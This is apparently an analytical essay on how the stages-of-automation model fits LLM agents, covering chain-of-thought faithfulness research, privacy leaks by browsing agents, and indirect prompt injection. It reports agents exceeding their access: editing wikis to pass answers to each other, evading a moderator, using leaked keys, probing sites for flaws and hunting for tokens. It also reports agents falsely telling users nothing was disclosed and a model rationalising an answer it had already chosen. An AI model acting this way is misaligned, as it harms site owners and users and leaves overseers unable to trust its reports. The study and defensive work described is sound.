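This table would give a manager a fair idea of what the agent did, but some of the labels are less certain than they look.

The model first requests one week of charges. It could have requested a month of charges or employees' notes on the account, and the notes might have shown that someone had already promised the customer a credit. Choosing a search means choosing among possible actions, which is the definition of decision selection. The choice also depends on some analysis, because a model that looks up the refund policy rather than the fraud policy has already inferred something about what went wrong.

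The original model provides a way to keep the stages separate. Parasuraman and colleagues included searching and filtering in information acquisition, so a machine that picks its own searches has a high level of automation at that stage. Decision selection then covers only choices about the customer's problem. This rule is workable and requires no change to the table, but the label "information acquisition" makes it easy to overlook choices that can determine the outcome. An agent that never opens the employees' notes will issue the refund, even if its later reasoning is flawless given what it read.

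The table has no row for the model's decision to stop searching. After the second pass, the model could have looked at the notes, asked the customer a question or checked whether her bank had already reversed a charge, but it requested a refund instead. The record doesn't show when the model had enough information, so a person reviewing the table would have to notice that the decision to stop is missing.

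The table splits the third pass into three rows, but the model may not separate those stages. It could write "The policy covers this, so I'll refund the second charge", which combines analysis and decision in one sentence. It could also write nothing and go straight to the refund request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides on each request whether to think, and that developers should not assume every response will begin with reasoning. If the model skips the reasoning, there is no text to label as analysis or decision, although the agent has clearly interpreted the charges and chosen a remedy.

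In the fourth pass, the agent looks up the account with the same tool it used in the first, this time to check whether the refund worked. Under a strict reading of the definitions, this is information acquisition again, but an engineer could just as reasonably call it the last part of carrying out the refund.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Whether the stages stay separate in this example depends on what "separate" means. It could mean that an observer can label each step with a stage, that the stages happen in order, or that a designer can set the level of automation at one stage without changing the others.

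**Labelling.** An agent's tool calls are fairly easy to label by stage. A developer can label most tools in advance, since a lookup acquires information and a refund changes something. The text between the calls is harder to label, and the formats that laboratories use offer little help. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how gpt-oss, a family of models with downloadable weights, writes its reasoning to a channel named "analysis" and can send function calls to another named "commentary". These channels separate thoughts from tool calls, as ReAct did with L and A, but they don't separate the four stages. The analysis channel contains all of the model's reasoning, including its choice of what to do, and a search and a refund are both function calls.

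Claude models can also write short progress updates for the person watching. An update covers what the model has just found and what it is about to do, so it combines analysis and decision by design. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that some code never refreshes an expired login token and that it is editing the file to fix this. A reader can easily tell the diagnosis from the decision here, but by the time she reads the update, the model has moved on to the edit.

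**Order.** The agent fails this test even on a simple complaint, because it returns to information acquisition after the refund. On a harder complaint it would move back and forth between stages more often. If one of the charges had still been pending, the model might have looked up how long pending charges last, found that they can disappear on their own, and then searched for the date of this one. Each pass through the loop is also a small cycle in which the model reads the latest observation, interprets it, chooses the next step and requests it.

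A defender of the four stages can reply that people work like this too. A clerk with the same complaint would glance at the account, suspect a duplicate, check the policy and look at the account again. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for such cycles and offered the sequence only as a useful simplification. If it was useful for clerks and controllers, who never followed it exactly, an agent's departures from it do not refute it.

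The reply is right about the order of the stages. It also answers most of the objection about labels, since a clerk's choice of which screen to open is no easier to classify. But it doesn't solve the problem of levels, because nobody could set separate levels for analysis and decision inside the clerk's head either. Designers got separate levels by using separate machines, and the shop could do the same, with one program that flags duplicate charges, another that issues refunds, and the clerk in between. The comparison with human thinking therefore suggests that the agent is more like the clerk than like the machines.

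The shop can set the level of automation separately for some stages. It could take away the agent's lookup tools and have a clerk paste the account and the policy into the conversation. Information acquisition would then be manual, but the agent would still interpret the records, choose a remedy and issue the refund.

The shop could also remove the refund tool, which would make action implementation manual. This would probably lower the level of decision automation too, because the agent could only recommend a refund and the clerk could turn it down. The decision would stay fully automatic only if the shop required her to carry out whatever the agent recommended. The National Research Council had encountered the same problem at the higher levels of decision automation.

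Analysis and decision are the hardest stages to keep separate. Suppose the shop wants a clerk to judge whether the charge is a duplicate and the agent to choose the remedy. The clerk can add her finding to the conversation, but if the account records are there too, the agent may reinterpret them and act on its own conclusion. A conventional program that takes only a diagnosis as input cannot do this. The shop can prevent the agent from doing it by giving it only the clerk's finding, but the agent would then know less about the customer when it chose a remedy.

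Wickens recommends the opposite arrangement, in which the agent would diagnose and the clerk would decide. The shop can remove the refund tool and instruct the model to report only facts. Removing the tool is a firm limit because the harness then has no refund function to run. The instruction is a much weaker limit, because the model could report that "the second charge qualifies for a refund under the policy," which is arguably a fact but leaves the clerk very little to decide. The model would also still choose which records to read.

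The controls that laboratories provide do not fill this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer an effort setting, which influences how much a model reasons. A model at low effort takes over just as much of the clerk's job but reasons less about it, so effort is not a level of automation. Anthropic describes the setting as governing how much work Claude puts into the whole response, so it doesn't apply to just one stage. A developer can switch reasoning off on some Claude models, but not on others, including Claude Fable 5.2. She also can't switch it on or off between a tool call and the reply that uses its result.

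Some earlier Claude models accept another control, which lets a developer force a call to a particular tool. The forced response begins with the tool call and contains no reasoning block, so fixing the decision this way also removes the written analysis that would normally come before it. Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models reject this option.

ReAct had a cruder control that was closer to what a designer would need. Yao and colleagues noted that a person could correct the agent by editing its thoughts while it worked. If the model wrote that the second charge was a duplicate, an employee could change this to say the charge was for a different order, and the model would choose its next action from the corrected context. Anthropic now requires developers to return a model's reasoning blocks unchanged during a run of tool calls, and the readable text in them is at most a summary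 written by another model, so the employee can no longer edit the diagnosis directly. She can still deny the refund request and explain why, and her explanation will be in the model's input on its next pass.

That remaining opportunity comes after the model has chosen the refund. The harness can step in at any tool call, so it can control what information reaches the model and which actions take effect. In the double-charge example, the model goes from "this is a duplicate" to "refund it" within its third output, between two tool calls, so the first thing the harness can block is a request that already contains the decision.

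A designer who wants a gap between analysis and decision can create one by ending the loop early. The shop could run the agent once with only its lookup tools, have a clerk read the finding and choose the remedy, and then start a second run to issue the refund. The same model could do both runs. This would be somewhat slower, and new information in the second run, such as a failed refund, might call for another decision. Designs that divide an agent into a planner and an executor build a similar break into the software, though not always between analysis and decision.

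## Does an agent's written reasoning show when it has decided?

If the shop ends the loop early, a clerk can read the agent's diagnosis before anyone issues a refund. But her review comes between analysis and decision only if the model has not already chosen a refund when it writes the diagnosis. The text usually puts the analysis first, as in "this is a duplicate, so I'll refund it", but the computation behind it may follow a different order. The experiments suggest that the order depends largely on how hard the task is.

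### Reasons that the text leaves out

Researchers often test written reasoning by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash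 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen key much more often (79.4%) than the supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

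Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text cannot record everything that affected an answer. The distinction is fair, but incomplete reasoning can still mislead a clerk. Suppose the agent favours a refund because the customer threatened to post a bad review, but its reasoning mentions only the refund policy. The clerk would check the policy, find that it applies and never consider the threat.

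These experiments examine what influenced an answer but don't show when the model settled on it. A model could leave the professor out of its reasoning and still be undecided until the last sentence.

### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, from all the text so far. Activations can carry information about a choice long before the model writes it, so the order of the text may not match the order of the computation. If a model writes its decision before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the decision. Putting the reasoning first makes that influence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

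Researchers look for early choices by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. A typical probe computes ŷ = σ(w·x), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and σ converts w·x into a probability. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

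Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both tests. Their scores fell early in the reasoning and rose to almost 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one over 80% of the time.

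The researchers then tried to change the choice. They took the model's average activations in cases with a tool call and subtracted the average in cases without one. As the model worked, they added a multiple of this difference to its activations to push it toward using a tool, or subtracted it to push the model away. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test and whether the push was toward or away from using a tool. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

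In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using tools, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that it had only the volume tool, and that it should set the volume to 100. When the push produced a tool call, the written reasoning often included an invented justification like this one.

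### What a probe can and cannot establish

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the choice. That information could be a decision, but it could also be a feature of the request that makes one choice likely. For example, if the request is "play Baby Shark" and the only tool is a volume control, anyone can predict that a sensible assistant will not call the tool.

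Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this by also predicting the choice from the input text alone. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Before any reasoning, the probe scored 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 from the text. After the reasoning it scored 0.98, but it may have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written. When the researchers trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 from the start. The method can therefore detect an early choice where one exists, but it found little sign of one in the model that reasoned.

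A probe may also detect an assessment that the model never acts on. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needed a tool, meaning it failed the task without one. The probes did well on all six models, yet the models often called tools they didn't need. The smallest model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. In terms of the four stages, the probes could detect something like the result of an analysis, but the model's decision often didn't follow it.

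The difficulty of the task matters too. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models not specially trained to reason. Their probes predicted almost perfectly whether a model would judge a sentence to be anachronistic, but did much worse on logic problems. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, written reasoning barely changed accuracy on anachronisms (87.4% to 87.8%) but raised accuracy on logic problems from 65.4% to 89.6%.

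| Experiment | What the probe predicted | AUROC before any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model calls a tool | Above 0.90 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the model needs a tool | 0.89–0.96 |
| Mendi and Bent | Whether the assistant speaks up | 0.66 |
| Cox and colleagues | Answer about an anachronism | 0.99–1.00 |
| Cox and colleagues | Answer to a logic problem | 0.69–0.88 |

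Pushing the activations gives stronger evidence than prediction because it shows that the direction the probe found can affect the outcome. It still doesn't show that the model had decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote its response, so the push could have acted at any point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own experiment. The excuses a model invents under an artificial push also don't show how often it invents excuses without one.

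### Settling on an action partway through

Another method is to interrupt the model as it reasons and make it choose immediately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where the agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model sees the whole map, reasons, and moves left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted 1,276 of these decisions at a total of 98,310 points in the reasoning.

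The model's preference changed six times on average before it settled. In the median case, it settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. The researchers could identify where the text committed to a move in 753 decisions, and in all but one of these the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. A person watching for a sentence such as "I'll go left" would therefore typically see it several hundred words after the preference had settled.

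This is good evidence against a fixed decision at the start, since early in the reasoning the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four moves. But the settling point can be identified only in hindsight, because it is defined as the point after which the preference never changed again. An observer at that moment could not have known whether a seventh change was coming.

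Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found the same lag in two much larger models, mainly on easy questions. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, a probe reading its activations predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The text lagged less on graduate-level science questions, where the probe and a second model reading the text got better at predicting the final answer at about the same rate.

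Some changes of mind in the text were real. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. When the reasoning reached the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer for Python 3. Across DeepSeek-R1's general-knowledge answers, written reconsiderations and similar turns were about half as frequent when the probe's confidence was high throughout as when it was not. The researchers found no consistent rule for whether the shift inside the model came before or after the sentence that expressed it.

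### When the model needs to write

Text should matter more on hard tasks because of how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are structured. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes something and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this idea to define a measure of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

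An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports the argument. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were as simple as those in earlier hint experiments, while others took several steps to use, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

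That standard is fairly generous, since it would accept a model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but said the numbers came from a dream. The models are also old now, but a 2026 replication with 11 models, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern. Models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, and followed complex ones hardly more often than chance. Undisclosed use of simple hints ranged from 3 percentage points above the baseline for the lowest models to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

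Written reasoning can also determine what an agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had agents archive files while background events locked and unlocked them. Each announcement named the file but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files, compared with about 2% with reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length did not give the same benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on the inserted text even though its own history contradicted it.

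So written reasoning is part of how an agent makes a choice, not just an explanation added afterward, at least when the choice depends on several earlier events. It may still omit factors that influenced the choice. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses that required written reasoning, and that this influence almost never appeared in the text.

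The argument from necessity probably applies better to analysis than to decision. Working out which files are locked takes many dependent steps, but once the agent has written down the answer, choosing whether to move a file takes very little computation and might never appear as a separate step.

### Telling analysis from decision in a transcript

A reader can usually sort the sentences of a transcript into findings and choices, though this takes some judgment. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions that agents stated in their reasoning with what they did. The measured rate of mismatches differed about tenfold depending on whether the stated decision was identified by a crude search for the last matching phrase or by an explicit tag. A developer can require such a tag to make the stated decision easy to find, but the tag does not show when the model settled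 on it.

Occasionally the written reasoning shows that an agent chose its answer before arguing for it. In one transcript from the 2026 replication, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned that the answer should be A, then wrote "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The text after this sentence looks like analysis, but its purpose is to support an answer already chosen. Without it, a reader would have had little reason to suspect that.

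A reader can therefore tell statements of analysis from statements of decision in the transcript, but cannot reliably tell which came first in the model. The double charge is an easy case because the two payments match and the policy plainly applies. A model could well favour the refund as soon as it has read the policy, before it writes that the second charge is a duplicate. In a harder complaint, with a pending charge and a disputed delivery, the model would have to do more of its reasoning in writing, and the clerk would be more likely to read that reasoning before the outcome was settled.

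She can block the refund in either case. But if the model already favoured a refund when it wrote the diagnosis, she may be reading an argument for the refund rather than an independent assessment of the charges. The shop could try leaving all mention of remedies out of the first run, so that the model has less reason to favour one, though none of these experiments tested that.

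## Is gathering information still harmless when an agent does it?

The shop's agent looked up the customer's charges and the refund policy before acting on the complaint. A manager worried about mistakes would probably put safeguards on the refund and not on the lookups. The older research would support that choice. Information acquisition counts as the lowest stage in the degree of automation, and Parasuraman and colleagues were comfortable with a high level of it in air traffic control as long as the system was reliable.

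Even then it was not entirely safe. In one experiment they cited, pilots looked for targets on the ground with the help of an automatic cue. When the cue pointed away from the target, the pilots were worse at finding it, even though they knew the cue was not perfectly reliable. A filter can do similar harm by greying out the wrong aircraft. But in these cases the machine only affects where a person looks, and any further harm depends on what she does next. A controller can also study an aircraft on her screen without anyone outside the room knowing.

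An agent on the web gathers information by sending requests to other people's computers. It then reads whatever they send back, which may include text written to influence it.

### What a request gives away

When a browser opens a web page, it sends the page's URL to the server that hosts the page, and the server often logs it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a URL can also carry data. If an attacker gets an agent to load a URL on his server with a customer's email address attached, he can read the email address in his log. The user may never notice, because an agent can load a link or an image in the background.

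An agent can disclose a user's information even when no attacker is involved. ChatGPT may offer a link to a car-search service with the user's city, London, already filled in, and OpenAI points out that following the link reveals to the service that she lives there. She probably accepts this because she wants to see cars nearby. Disclosures that the task doesn't need are harder to justify.

Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, gave shopping agents requests mixed with irrelevant personal details. In one example, a user wants affordable glucose test strips, and her emails reveal that she is divorced. An agent might mention the divorce in the search box, or search only for test strips and then click a filter for divorce-party supplies. The shop learns about the divorce either way. In 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, agents disclosed irrelevant facts about five times as often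 through clicks and other navigation as through typed text. The ratio is rough, because the models were old and another language model did much of the counting. But it suggests a safeguard that inspects only what an agent types would miss most of these disclosures.

Newer models have the same problem. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on simulated websites. The agent first ran an errand on one site, where it saw a private fact about the user, such as their subscription plan. On a second site, it could choose an option that matched the fact, such as the help guide for that plan, or a general option that worked just as well. The user had told it, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

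The agents chose the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. Agents that skipped the first errand, and so had no secret to reveal, chose the general option 87.2% of the time.

The agents often applied the instruction to clicks, though one could argue that opening a help guide isn't "telling" a website anything and that many users would do the same. In 840 sessions, an agent had written down the secret but still chose the general option, and in all but one of these it cited the instruction in its reasoning. In another group of 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, then revealed it 56.7% of the time. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent falsely assured the user at the end that it had disclosed nothing.

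Searches can also reveal a fact in pieces. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between a company's private documents and the public web. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. The private documents give the figure as 15%. The next question depends on that number, so the agent includes it in a third search. Anyone who sees all three searches can guess the company's growth, although no single search states it.

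The researchers had a second model try to infer private facts from the agent's web searches alone. When the agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the second model at least partly succeeded on 34.0% of tasks. The researchers then trained the agent in two ways.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
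| Trained to solve tasks without leaking | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for success alone made the agent leak more, partly because it searched more. The agent with privacy training also searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%, so much of the leakage was unnecessary for the work. The 6.5% is probably too optimistic, since a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found about twice as many leaks as the usual one on the same 100 tasks. On the other hand, the experiment assumes an observer who sees every search, as a search company might but most websites would not.

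### Reads that change something

By convention, retrieving a web page should be harmless. W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, holds in *Safe interactions* that software incurs no obligation by retrieving something. It says it is wrong to publish a link that charges a credit card or subscribes someone to a mailing list, because search engines may follow the link.

Nothing enforces this convention. Google's Web Accelerator, released in 2005, loaded links in advance. Willison (2005) explained in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that inside a password-protected application, this could amount to clicking every "delete this" link without the confirmation prompt that normally gave people time to reconsider. He noted that the technical standard allowed exceptions, because it said only that retrieval requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything other than retrieve.

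An agent logged in to its user's accounts could cause the same kind of accident. It might confirm a booking just by opening a link in an email to see what it is. A site that publishes a page for every new search term would also make the agent's search public.

Agents can also deliberately use access meant for research to write. In 2026, OpenAI was training agents on a web-research benchmark when the agents found that they could edit public wikis. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they made about 13,000 edits to a dormant German site in one week in June. The agents left each other answers, apparently because their tasks had a time limit. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ".

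Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents "wrote to several internet sites". The agents made these edits to get their research done, unlike the deletions of 2005, which were accidents. The practical lesson for designers is still similar. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* concludes that businesses can't treat nominally read-only access as a complete security boundary.

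The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that some of the agents' edits were intended to make a citation tool fetch data from other websites, as Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation*. In terms of the four stages, those agents tried to implement an action to acquire information.

### The cost to whoever answers

Each request also uses a little of someone else's computer. A clerk who reads twenty pages puts almost no load on a website, but Wikimedia counted millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries from OpenAI's agents. It thinks they may have contributed to a partial service outage in May 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) identifies the service as the Wikidata Query Service. In a public statement reported by Greig, Wikimedia said that its employees increasingly have to clean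 up after AI agents, and that many smaller sites could not afford an investigation like its own.

Some websites limit automated access, and agents have found ways around the limits. Fortune (2026) describes agents that used other people's access keys to take crime statistics from an FBI site. The owner of one key had left it exposed on GitHub. The statistics were public, and the researchers who discovered the agents' behavior stressed that the agents had only bypassed restrictions on bots.

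Other cases were more serious. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents looked for security flaws in data providers' sites during routine tasks. Australia also disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. A permission system that approved the goal of fetching public data would not have ruled out these methods.

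### When reading turns into acting

Whatever an agent reads enters the same context as its user's instructions. If someone hides instructions in that material, the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email disguised as a routine message about a company restructuring. Among ordinary chores, it included an instruction to send an employee's name and address to an outside system, and claimed that the recipient's AI assistant was fully authorised to send them. In tests, a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a process for new employees. The attack worked half the time, although the user had asked only for reading and analysis.

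Older automation could also act on bad input, as it did on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. But a sensor can only report a wrong value for whatever it measures, and a conventional controller can respond only as its designers programmed it to, whereas an email can be about anything and an agent can respond with any tool it has. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that an agent that views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser becomes a more valuable target the more it can do for its user.

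Early injections were often blunt commands, which current models resist better. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks swindlers use on people. Programs that screen incoming text usually miss the well-developed ones, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what a successful attack can do. An attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the agent) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party). Following a link can be a sink, so an agent that can only read the web may still give an attacker both a source and a sink.

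### How products treat reading and writing

Many permission systems still treat reading as safer than acting. Claude Code, for example, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting with far fewer prompts, in which file reads and text searches run without approval because they can't modify anything. However, edits to files in the user's project also run without approval, since the user can review them later, while web page fetches and most commands go through an automatic check.

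So Anthropic distinguishes roughly between effects that stay inside the project and effects that might reach beyond it, which fits the evidence better than distinguishing between reading and writing. It also scans what tools return, including the file reads that need no approval, and adds a warning to the context if the text looks like an injection.

Reading files on the user's own machine can also cause trouble. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode is supposed to block this kind of search, but the built-in tools for reading files and searching text are exempt from its automatic check. Whether the search is checked may therefore depend on which tool the agent uses.

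OpenAI distinguishes between individual web addresses. Before an agent automatically loads an address, the software looks for exactly that address in an index of public pages, compiled without access to anyone's conversations. The agent can load the address if it is in the index. Otherwise, the software has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but rejected it because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

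This defends well against addresses with stolen data attached, because such addresses are unlikely to be in the index. It would not stop the leaks that Shahriar and colleagues measured. On a real website, the help guide for a subscription plan would probably have an ordinary public address, and the agent would reveal the user's plan by choosing that guide. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself.

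A stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, limits ChatGPT's browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This prevents websites from learning from the agent's browsing and the agent from accidentally clicking anything on them. But saved pages can still contain injections, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that these may affect the accuracy of an answer. Data may also escape through connected apps, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. The setting also makes browsing less useful for current information, since a saved copy of a courier's page can't show whether a parcel arrived this morning.

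### Can a designer list the risky reads?

A defender of the usual rule could say that most reading is harmless and that a designer can list the exceptions. For instance, the shop might check live web requests but let the agent consult its own records freely.

This is mostly right for load and side effects. The shop can give the agent a read-only database account and cap the number of requests it sends. Websites are harder to classify because the shop doesn't know how each one responds to a request, but it could reasonably treat them all as risky.

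A list works less well for disclosure, because what a request reveals depends on what the agent already knows. If an agent opens the guide to the Plus plan without knowing the user's plan, it discloses nothing about her. In AgentTell, though, an agent that held one secret picked any given option matching a different secret only 1.2% of the time, so a website that knew it was dealing with such an agent could infer a good deal from its choice. A list would therefore have to include the same link in one session and exclude it in another. Likewise, in MosaicLeaks, the third search was revealing only because of the first two.

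The designer could list sensitive facts instead of risky reads. The models in AgentTell already seem to protect some kinds of facts. They rarely revealed which bank or health provider a user had, but usually revealed personal attributes and account settings, such as an occupation or a subscription plan. A designer's list would probably have gaps too. It would also need exceptions, since the car-search service has to know that the user lives in London.

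For injections, the list would have to include everything an outsider can write. At the shop, that covers the customer's complaint and any delivery note she typed with her order, even if the agent reads both from the shop's own database.

### What a safeguard has to check

Suppose the shop lets its agent look up missing parcels on couriers' websites. Before a request leaves, a safeguard would need to establish:

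- who will receive it, including after any redirect
- what it would reveal to them, given what the agent has read and the requests it has already sent
- whether it could change anything, especially on a site where the agent is logged in
- how much load it would add to the agent's earlier requests

The second item is the hardest, because the safeguard can't judge what a request reveals without access to the information the agent has. Anthropic's automatic check for auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results, so that injected text can't influence it. That is a sensible precaution, but if the agent found the user's plan on an earlier page, such a check couldn't detect that opening the Plus guide reveals it. A check that also read the page could catch the leak, but an injection on the page might then mislead it.

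The shop can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent less to reveal. In AgentTell, agents noted the secret in 93.3% of sessions when the first errand required it and in 25.5% when it didn't. Once they had noted it, they revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases. Roh and colleagues found that removing irrelevant personal details before the agent started improved its success at shopping by up to 17.9%, so protecting privacy doesn't have to make the agent worse at its task. For a missing parcel, the agent may need only the tracking number, not the customer's name or complaint history.

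When the result comes back, the safeguard should record who could have written it and limit what the agent can do based on it. Some designs fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. A simpler rule would require a clerk's approval for any refund that follows a visit to an outside website. If the agent proposes refunding a customer because the courier's page lists her parcel as lost, the clerk should be able to see that the request depends on a page the shop doesn't control.

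## Do deep research assistants stop at acquisition and analysis?

If letting an agent act on what it reads is risky, the shop could use one that only gathers and interprets information, and leave every decision to its staff. Deep research assistants look like such agents. They search many sources over several minutes or longer and return a report with citations. They appear to highly automate acquisition and analysis but automate little of decision selection and action implementation, which is roughly what Wickens recommends when a failure would be serious. Whether they fit this profile in practice depends on what they choose during the search, what they put in the report and which tools the company connects to them.

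### From a question to a report

Suppose the shop's manager wants to know which couriers are best for fragile parcels. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, she would describe the result she needs, and could limit the search to particular websites or add her own files. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, then proposes a research plan that she can edit. The plan might divide the question into damage rates, prices, insurance and delivery times. She can watch the search and interrupt it to change its focus. The finished report links to its sources and comes with a history of the research.

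Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a similar process, in which the agent plans, searches, reads, repeats the cycle and then writes. A typical task takes about 80 searches and costs developers $1 to $3, while a more thorough version may make up to 160. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and none can run for more than an hour. Developers can choose to review the agent's plan first, but by default it starts work immediately.

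The agent repeats the cycle because early results change what is worth looking for. OpenAI trained the first version of its assistant on difficult browsing tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model learned to plan a series of steps and to backtrack when necessary.

One of OpenAI's examples is a question about a 2012 article in the journal *Scientific Reports* that did not mention plasmonics, a branch of optics. The agent identified four candidates and noted that it should exclude some because they were about plasmonics. It then connected the articles to a particular materials science conference and based many of its later searches on that connection.

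### What the agent leaves out

In that example, the agent's analysis determined what it acquired next. In a research task, choices like this can also remove options from the reader's decision. Suppose a small regional courier doesn't publish its damage rate. The agent may find nothing useful about it, drop it and write a report comparing three national couriers. The manager can choose freely among the three, but she doesn't know there was a fourth. Narrowing the options to a few is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for decision selection, and here the agent did it before writing the report.

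The agent also decides when it has read enough. Google lets it do so within the time limit, and Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes searches that build on each other while Claude decides what to investigate next. Stopping early can weaken the results. When OpenAI tested its 2025 model on expert-level tasks, the model did better the more it browsed. But a report based on too few searches can read as smoothly as a thorough one.

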